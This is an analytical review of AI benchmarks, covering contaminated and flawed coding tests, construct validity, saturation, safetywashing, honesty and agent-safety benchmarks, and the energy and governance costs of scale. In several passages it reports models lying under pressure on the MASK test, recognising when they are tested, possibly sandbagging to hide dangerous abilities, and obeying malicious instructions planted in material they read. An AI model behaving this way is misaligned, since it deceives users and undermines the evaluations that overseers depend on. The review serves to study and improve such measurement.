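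In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes that the description had left out.

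The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description and code alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that tests models, listed a top score of 97.0% on 1 September 2026. The leading model therefore failed only 15 of the 500 problems and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. OpenAI called these problems extremely difficult or impossible, and a strong model may guess some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code. The leading model probably passed some of the others from memory. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description.

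OpenAI did not estimate how many points of any score came from memory, and models have also clearly become better programmers. Its audit concentrated on problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. METR (2026) looked for errors in that direction by paying four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the hidden tests. They found many of the changes not good enough to accept. If an official took the pass rate as the share of faults a model can repair, some errors would therefore have made that share look too high and others too low, and nobody could have worked out the size of these errors from the score.

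Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has harder problems in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would use the new benchmark on a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of safety. Within eight months the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Anyone who had read the rise as a measure of new ability would have had to reconsider that reading.

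### What a test measures

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even when it is uncontaminated and its results are reported honestly. Bean's team of 29 reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% had evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a model's lead was real or due to chance.

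A paper may leave out evidence of validity and still describe a sound test, so the review does not show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. It also covers only conference papers, which excludes many tests that companies build. But if a developer offers an official a reasoning score as grounds for trusting a legal assistant, somebody has to show that the test involves the kind of reasoning lawyers need. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The numbers in these questions are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

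In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank models similarly, and benchmarks that measure different qualities should agree less. The rankings often didn't follow this pattern. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with one another. In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two rankings better than a shared subject did.

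One of their cases is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. It includes questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ agreed more with their rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test in recent commercial releases, so a developer could report progress on bias when its model has mainly improved at reasoning.

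Desai and colleagues caution that general ability may raise scores on many tests at once, which would make different qualities look alike even if every test were sound. Their results are therefore a better reason to examine a benchmark than to reject it. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of what they will do in use.

Several provisions of European law already rely on benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre review about 100 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks and conclude that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they evaluate. They collected work that mainly criticises benchmarks, by following citations from well-known critiques, so the review can identify problems but cannot show how common they are.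 More than half of the publications date from 2023 or later. Criticism grew as benchmarks multiplied and became more influential, which fits Goodhart's law, but greater attention to benchmarks could also explain it.

### When the leading models score alike

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language benchmarks. They took the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth best $s_5$, divided it by an estimate $SE_\Delta$ of the chance error in that gap, and turned the result into an index:

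$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right].$$

The index is near 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and near 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, defined as an index of 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the chance error. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of test questions with its square root. For example, suppose the best program in a digit-recognition contest with 10,000 images scores 98.5% and the fifth best scores 98.1%. Their method treats the test as if it had 100 images and gives an index of 0.95, or very high saturation. With all 10,000 images, the index is 0.008, which they would class as very low. When they repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but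 only 18.3% remained in the same category. The order is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated. They also report that larger tests were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller chance error.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Benchmarks with private test questions seemed no less saturated than public ones, but the sample had only four private ones. Private questions could still prevent contamination even if they don't slow saturation, because models can saturate an uncontaminated test by becoming more capable.

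Saturation may therefore be good news, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. If a test is valid and every leading model passes it, the models can do the task. The postal regulator doesn't need to know which of five classifiers is best if all of them misread few enough digits. Saturation is more of a problem for an official who uses a test to track a growing ability, because the score stops rising even if the ability keeps growing.

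### Better tests and the alternative to them

Some of these problems have practical remedies. If an independent tester runs every model under the same conditions and publishes all the results, developers have no private scores to choose from. Keeping the questions secret makes contamination less likely, and replacing them regularly gives developers less time to tune their models to the test. The speech contests that NIST scored in the 1980s already had some of these protections.

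Tests based on paid work can also be closer than exam questions to what people use models for. OpenAI recommends tests like GDPval, in which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Human judges can notice faults that an automatic test would miss, but grading by people is slow and expensive. An index of finished projects also doesn't measure whether an agent might leak the client's files while doing the work. And the 41.3% comes from the developer's own announcement, so competition and selective reporting can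 affect this index too.

Secrecy makes a test's faults harder to find. SWE-bench Verified is public, so OpenAI could name the problems it found faulty, and anyone can look them up and disagree. If a company had kept those 500 problems secret, outsiders would have seen only the score. An independent body could keep the questions secret and let outside experts inspect them under supervision. But it would need money and staff, and it would have to keep replacing the questions and any experts who went to work for a developer.

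Officials who gave up on shared tests would have to judge models more by developers' own measurements, such as the losses OpenAI published for its private code, which nobody outside the company can rerun. Singh and colleagues could expose private testing on Chatbot Arena because outsiders could observe the contests on the site. If a developer instead tried 27 variants on an internal test and published the best result, they would have no data to examine.

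## Can safety be pursued as one more benchmark?

Researchers who compete for higher scores in reasoning or programming could also compete to make models safer if safety had a score. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued for this approach and helped build many of the tests it requires.

The argument for pursuing safety as a benchmark takes the optimisation norm as given. Machine learning researchers work where they can show progress, so anyone who wants them to take up a neglected problem has to give them a way to measure progress on it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes four problems as ready for research: making systems withstand hazards, detecting hazards, steering systems, and reducing the hazards of deploying them.

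The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Hendrycks wrote with Thomas Woodside, gives practical advice on turning such problems into benchmarks. A benchmark should have at least a few thousand test examples, so that researchers can detect an improvement of 1%. Initial scores should be low, and grading should be automatic. The benchmark's makers should publish a simple method and a better one, to show that progress is possible. They should also report a single overall number, because this makes researchers more likely to use the benchmark.

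Most of this advice concerns what makes a benchmark popular, and a popular benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. The single number is also an example of the scalarization that Hua and Raley criticise. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that researchers can game any benchmark and that solving a benchmark does not solve the underlying problem.

Hendrycks has worked on several safety benchmarks. ETHICS tests whether models recognise everyday moral judgements. MACHIAVELLI records harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games. WMDP tests knowledge that could help somebody make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. His centre also ran the SafeBench competition, which paid $250,000 to the makers of eight benchmarks chosen from nearly a hundred entries (Center for AI Safety, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*). One winner, AgentDojo, tests whether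 an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Another, Cybench, has forty professional-level hacking exercises. Anthropic and the American and British AI safety institutes had already used Cybench to evaluate models, so a well-made test can come into use quickly.

### Safetywashing

Hendrycks also helped write the best-known criticism of safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. They compared 26 chat models of the time in three steps:

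1. They collected the models' scores on 12 ability benchmarks, including MMLU, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. If $B$ is the table of rescaled scores and $PC_1$ the list of weights, the capabilities score of model $i$ is $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$. This one number captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.
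3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement was Spearman's correlation, which is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for opposite ones. For $n$ models without ties, with $d_i$ the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If five models rank in the same order on a safety test as they do on capability, except that the second and third are swapped, $\rho$ is $1 - 12/120$, or 90%. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer.

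| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
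| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get past a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA was at least as close to general ability as a typical ability test. A developer who trains a larger model can expect a higher TruthfulQA score without having worked on truthfulness, and can then present that gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. It can be unintentional, since people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research.

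The choice of formula alone can create the problem. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Suppose a model always states confidence $c$ and is right a share $a$ of the time. Its Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, is

$$(c-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, combines calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) with a term that rewards accuracy. An overconfident model can therefore score better than a well-calibrated one. A model with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy scores 0.21, while one with 99% confidence and 90% accuracy scores about 0.10. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. When they used only calibration error, the correlation was 20.1%.

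A test with a high correlation can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation matters for deciding who deserves credit and where to spend research money. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers leave such problems to scaling and work on those that will persist. An official deciding whether a product is good enough needs to know the level of risk, and has less reason to care how the developer reduced it. The Brier score can also be a sound way to compare two calibration techniques on the same model.

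A low correlation with capability proves even less, since a benchmark with random scores would have one too. WMDP correlates with capability about as strongly as QuALITY does, but negatively. Its makers count knowledge as a danger, so a developer can't use it for safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from imagined future risks to research problems, is counterproductive. They measured alignment with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which reward answers people like. Someone who worries that a very capable system might pursue the wrong goals would hardly accept such benchmarks as a test of that. The correlations are a reason not to measure alignment with these benchmarks, but they are little evidence against the theory.

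### Separating safety from ability

Several members of the same group then built a test meant to avoid this problem, described in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They point out that a person who sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but not dishonest, so testing a model's honesty requires first finding out what it believes. They ask the model neutral questions about a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and treat consistent answers as its belief. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to claim something false. If its claim contradicts its belief, they count it as a lie, whether or not the belief was true.

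Across 27 models tested on MASK, accuracy rose with training compute (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. MASK counts a response as a lie only if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. Smaller models probably know fewer facts and so have fewer beliefs to contradict, which may explain part of the negative correlation. MASK also does not count evasion as lying, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score.

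Other researchers have begun to use the test. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses it in an attempt to make models more honest by adjusting their internal activity. Hendrycks hoped a safety metric would prompt this kind of work.

*PropensityBench* (2025) also found little connection between ability and safety. It measures models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and its safety scores correlated at only about 0.10 with Chatbot Arena ratings. The paper used Chatbot Arena to measure general ability, although *Safetywashing* had examined it as a benchmark for alignment.

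Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give reasons to be careful with all such correlations. They ran up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, one of which was AgentDojo. Another, R-Judge, asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe and reports F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share $\pi$ of records that are unsafe. With $\pi = 0.527$, its score is

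$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} \approx 0.690.$$

This beat five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Models' F1 scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their MMLU scores. When Wang and colleagues scored models only on how well they recognised the safe records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 on the first nine models they tested. A benchmark's correlation with capability therefore depends on the metric and on the models in the sample. *Safetywashing* recommends that the makers of new safety tests report this correlation, but the figure could be out of date within a few model releases.

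The agent benchmarks also ranked models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. It came last at recognising safe records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. But AgentHarm scores correlated fairly well with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after adjustment for the models' knowledge, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so this is some evidence that researchers can measure at least one narrow part of safety separately from knowledge.

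### Is safety a different kind of question?

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, doubt that better metrics will be enough. They write that for most of its history, the field asked whether machines can behave intelligently. Researchers could avoid defining intelligence by choosing tasks that came with a standard of success, such as detecting a bird in a photograph or playing Go, which already has rules. Lotfi and colleagues call these problems "world-side". The field now also asks whether machines can behave intelligently while remaining aligned, interpretable, safe and governable. These problems are "human-side" in their terms, because people have to work out what those words require, and they disagree.

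Fairness is one of their examples, because reasonable definitions of it can be incompatible. Suppose a program predicts which applicants will default on a loan. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 will default, and in another group of 100, only 20 will. In both groups the program flags 80% of the future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags do default, so by those two measures it treats the groups alike. But in the first group it flags 40 defaulters and 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers (20%), while in the second it flags 16 defaulters and 4 of the 80 reliable borrowers (5%). A reliable borrower in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be denied a loan by mistake. Collecting more data would not settle which measure a leaderboard should use.

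Decades of experience gave researchers some confidence that higher capability scores meant better systems. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody has established this for alignment or safety scores. If researchers compete over such scores, they will make rapid progress towards whichever definition of alignment or safety became popular first. They may also abandon ideas that would have proved useful later. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. No benchmark for intelligence would have led anyone to look there. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas a field has lost, so the size of the loss is unknown.

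One objection is that safety needs more measurement. Lotfi and colleagues agree that it needs metrics. They object only to letting metrics dominate the choice of research before anyone has checked that those metrics track the goal. They exempt energy efficiency and response time, since engineers can measure both directly.

This is a good distinction, but it separates safety from capability less neatly than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. In a standard safety test of image classifiers, an attacker may change each colour value in a picture by at most 8/255 of its range. Checking whether the classifier still names the object correctly takes no more judgement than checking whether it read a digit correctly. AgentDojo can likewise check the state of a simulated workplace to see whether an agent did what the attacker wanted. Some capability tests, however, rest on contested judgement. Chatbot Arena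 depends on its visitors' tastes, and ImageNet's labels have included "harlot", which nobody can verify from a photograph.

Whether a safety benchmark can be trusted seems to depend on whether people have agreed on what counts as a failure and can compare scores with what later happens in use. A company that runs thousands of AI agents can count how often attackers hijack them and check whether agents with better scores are hijacked less often. People could come to trust a safety benchmark this way, as they did capability benchmarks. No such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, and collecting one would require letting it happen. Lotfi and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing for the worst risks.

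### Ethics, intelligence and a single score

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) make the stronger claim that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. Researchers have tried to use moral dilemmas as test questions. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing somebody off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person to save five, yet many people would divert the trolley and refuse to push. Philosophers use such cases to investigate why the two choices seem different, but a benchmark needs a correct answer to each question, so its makers have to assume that there is one and that they know it. LaCroix and Luccioni add that real-world conditions would prevent such measurement even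 if ethics had objective answers.

LaCroix and Luccioni propose talking about values rather than ethics, because people who do so have to say whose values they mean. This leaves more room for benchmarks than their main claim suggests. For example, a hospital with written confidentiality rules can test whether an AI assistant follows them, as long as it presents the score as conformity with its own rules. The correlations in *Safetywashing* support LaCroix and Luccioni on another point, since more capable models did better on the ETHICS benchmark and worse on sycophancy. A model can therefore identify what people consider wrong without behaving any better.

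In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare machine learning benchmarks with IQ tests. They call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that the word both describes and praises someone's abilities. Test makers therefore have to decide which abilities deserve praise. Some psychologists have tried to avoid that decision by studying Spearman's $g$, a statistical factor that reflects how people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. But researchers have long worried that $g$ may change with the set of tasks, and calculating it does not show which tasks matter. Binet and Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties. British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic courses, which required a different judgement about what the results were for.

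The capabilities score in *Safetywashing* closely resembles $g$. It summarises 12 tests, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and a researcher who chose other tests could get a different score and different correlations. This doesn't make the score arbitrary, but "general capabilities" is too broad a name for it.

Safety is also a thick concept, like health, which Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use as an example. Doctors still measure blood pressure without mistaking it for health as a whole. The comparison with IQ is therefore a better argument against a single safety score than against measuring particular risks.

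### Which questions suit a benchmark

A benchmark suits a safety question if people can describe the failure in advance and recognise it when it happens. Examples include resistance to a known attack, calibration, and refusal of listed harmful tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks their makers had specified beforehand. Finding failures that nobody has thought of requires a more open search, such as letting testers attack a system however they like or watching how several AI agents behave together.

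Even for a known risk, a score shows how a model responds to test questions but not how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are. In the tests they used, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real conversations, about 0.14% of requests were hateful and 5.93% sexual. Multiplying these rates gives about 69 unrefused hateful requests and 9,000 unrefused sexual ones per million requests. Yu and colleagues print about 1,200 for the sexual requests, which does not follow from their formula. The estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test questions, and it leaves out how much harm each answer does. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity.

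Risk also depends on who uses a product. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on invented scenarios in which American teenagers raise mental-health problems. No real teenagers took part. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time, but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as great for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. In the AI Now Institute's *Ex Googlers Are Planning AI Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, Sarah Myers West, who helps lead that policy research centre, compares this to medicine, where regulators judge a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. Evidence for such judgements comes from trials with the people concerned and from records of what went wrong afterwards.

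Benchmarks are also poor at measuring rare failures. If a model passes all 3,000 questions of a representative test, its true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 0.1%. At a million such requests a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures daily. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, adds that it is difficult to prove a model lacks a dangerous ability, since the model may be underperforming on purpose. Developers and officials therefore need safeguards that work even if the test was wrong, such as limits on what the model can access and people who can shut it down.

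Other questions concern what people are willing to accept. The postal regulator can use a benchmark to measure how often a classifier misreads a crossed seven. Deciding how many misdelivered letters are tolerable, and who should compensate the people who were waiting for them, is a matter for public hearings, legislation and courts.

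## Where does the pursuit of scale conflict with governance aims?

Even a valid benchmark score doesn't measure the resources used to achieve it, including electricity, other people's writing and pictures, and computing power that few rivals can afford. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) build a general case against scale on the use of such resources. They accept that larger models are sometimes better, but they object to researchers treating size as a mark of good work. They argue that this makes the demand for computing unsustainable, draws attention away from problems that small models could solve, and concentrates power in a few companies.

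As evidence of a norm, they cite a review of a paper on calibration. The reviewer wondered whether the paper's problem "would vanish as the data and model become larger", and asked the researchers to demonstrate it. A researcher interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* described a similar request.

### Problems that small models can solve

Varoquaux and colleagues take many of their examples from medicine. In a study that predicted the outcomes of epilepsy surgery, deep learning did no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Another team reported good results from deep learning on hospital records, but the paper's appendices show that logistic regression did equally well. On tables of business data, decision-tree methods predict better and train faster than neural networks. A robot that could serve dishes used a vision network with only 11 million parameters.

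These cases show that small models are enough for many useful tasks. They are weaker evidence that researchers neglect such tasks, since somebody did the research in each case, and Varoquaux and colleagues also cite surveys that found companies use linear and tree-based models most. Showing neglect would require comparing the effort researchers put into such problems with the good that solving them would do.

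A more recent finding supports the view that size is overrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report credits this to careful selection and cleaning of the smaller model's data. But that model still has 32 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study.

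### Energy

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. Data centres accounted for about 1.7% of the world's electricity consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts at 28,600 TWh. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's total.

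Varoquaux and colleagues quoted an older IEA forecast of 1,000 TWh in 2026, which looks much too high even allowing for its inclusion of cryptocurrencies. They were right that consumption would rise, and about why greater efficiency might not prevent it. When a technology becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

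The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Over the same period, people have taken up video generation, long reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Suppose one query in every hundred changes from a simple answer to a task that needs 1,000 times as much energy. The average energy per query becomes

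$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1000 \approx 11$$

times what it was, which cancels a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Emissions from training have grown too. Varoquaux and colleagues estimated that training a language model emits up to 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Stanford HAI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted the equivalent of 72,816 tonnes, about 130 times as much.

Data centres do moderate damage globally. The IEA expects their emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the electricity sector's total. The strain can be much worse locally, where a new data centre may require power plants and lines that take years to build. Whether the data centre raises its neighbours' bills depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for the upgrades.

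Varoquaux and colleagues also doubted that the industry could pay for its growth, and pointed to OpenAI's estimated loss of $5 billion in 2024. So far investors have continued to fund it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. Revenue has also grown, and the IEA says major model providers reported a fivefold rise over a year. Sales and share prices don't prove that the spending will pay off, however, and the IEA warns that it depends on market sentiment.

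### Data that nobody can inspect

LAION-5B contains over 5 billion captioned pictures and is used to train image generators. At ten seconds a picture, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 7,000 years to look through 5 billion. A researcher later reported that LAION collections contained images of child sexual abuse, and several websites took the collections down. By then developers had trained dozens of image generators on versions of them.

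Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect data faster than anyone can record what is in it. They recommended curating and documenting datasets instead of taking in everything on the web. A year earlier, in *Against Scale*, Alex Hanna and Tina Park had criticised "scale thinking", a commitment to efficient growth that influences which problems technologists consider worth solving.

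Asking authors for consent makes it hard to expand training data efficiently. Leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. At 1,000 tokens a page, ten trillion tokens fill ten billion pages, too many for any developer to contact every author. Developers have mostly copied text first and dealt with objections later. Anthropic settled one copyright suit for $1.5 billion.

Inspectors can still learn a lot from samples. As with test questions, if 3,000 random items show no sign of a problem, it probably affects no more than about one item in 1,000. That is precise enough to estimate which languages are underrepresented in a dataset, but not to find rare illegal material. If one picture in a million is illegal, a set of 5 billion contains 5,000 such pictures, and a sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including any. Automated searches can help, but outsiders could search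 LAION only because its makers had published it.

### Who can afford to take part

Companies produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released the most.

This figure partly reflects how Epoch AI chooses models for the underlying list. Epoch AI includes a model if, for example, it advances the state of the art or researchers cite it often. If scale is the usual way to set a record, companies with the most chips will dominate a list of record-setters, whatever universities contribute in other ways.

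The gap in computing power is nonetheless real. Varoquaux and colleagues price an H100, a leading AI chip of the time, at up to $40,000. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A university group that spent $4 million on 100 of these chips would own 1/171,000 of that capacity. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found that academic teams working without companies had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing. This decline coincided with a growing gap in computing power, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

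Varoquaux and colleagues also worried that graduates were leaving for industry, but newer figures are evidence against this. The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the growth went to academia rather than industry, according to a summary in Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*. Graduates who stay in academia may still lack the chips to study the largest models.

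They also argue that expensive models push companies towards customers they once refused, citing OpenAI, which softened its ban on military uses in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed similar bans between 2024 and 2026. The need for revenue could explain these decisions, but so could government pressure or a change of mind about national defence.

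### Less disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might publish. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on, so outsiders can't check for the contamination that makes benchmark results hard to trust.

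The 17-point drop probably exaggerates the decline, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the criteria. They also scored six companies in 2025 on information they gathered themselves, whereas the 2024 edition had relied on reports that companies agreed to submit. Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs published the compute and energy used for its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the year's 95 notable models.

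Size doesn't force a company to be secretive. IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressure on the whole industry. Five of the largest developers scored in the middle, perhaps because they wanted to avoid a bad ranking but had little to gain from a very good one. If so, a public ranking encourages transparency only up to a point.

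### Why developers hurry

Testing takes time, and a developer that spends longer on it may lose customers to a faster rival. Suppose a company could delay a new model by a month for more tests. Let $H$ be the harm from a serious accident, $\Delta p$ the amount by which the tests would lower its probability, $s$ the share of the harm that the company itself would bear, and $C$ the cost of the delay to the company. A company that looks only at its own accounts waits if

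$$s\,\Delta p\,H > C.$$

A developer might refuse to slow down alone and still welcome a rule that slowed everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a company could delay a release to run safety tests, and that the tests would make an accident causing $100 billion of harm one percentage point less likely. The delay would save society $1 billion on average. If the company would bear a tenth of the harm, it would save only $100 million, so it won't wait if it expects to lose $300 million in sales. But if every rival also waited, the company would lose fewer sales to them. Its loss might fall to $50 million, and it would then accept the delay.

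Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon thinks the two companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. This is one person's informed judgement.

The main test case has become Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with one that separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

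For example, the July 2026 version covers a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to invent a new biological weapon. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises to extend at least its existing level of protection to more kinds of misuse, identify the most worrying paths to such a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers.

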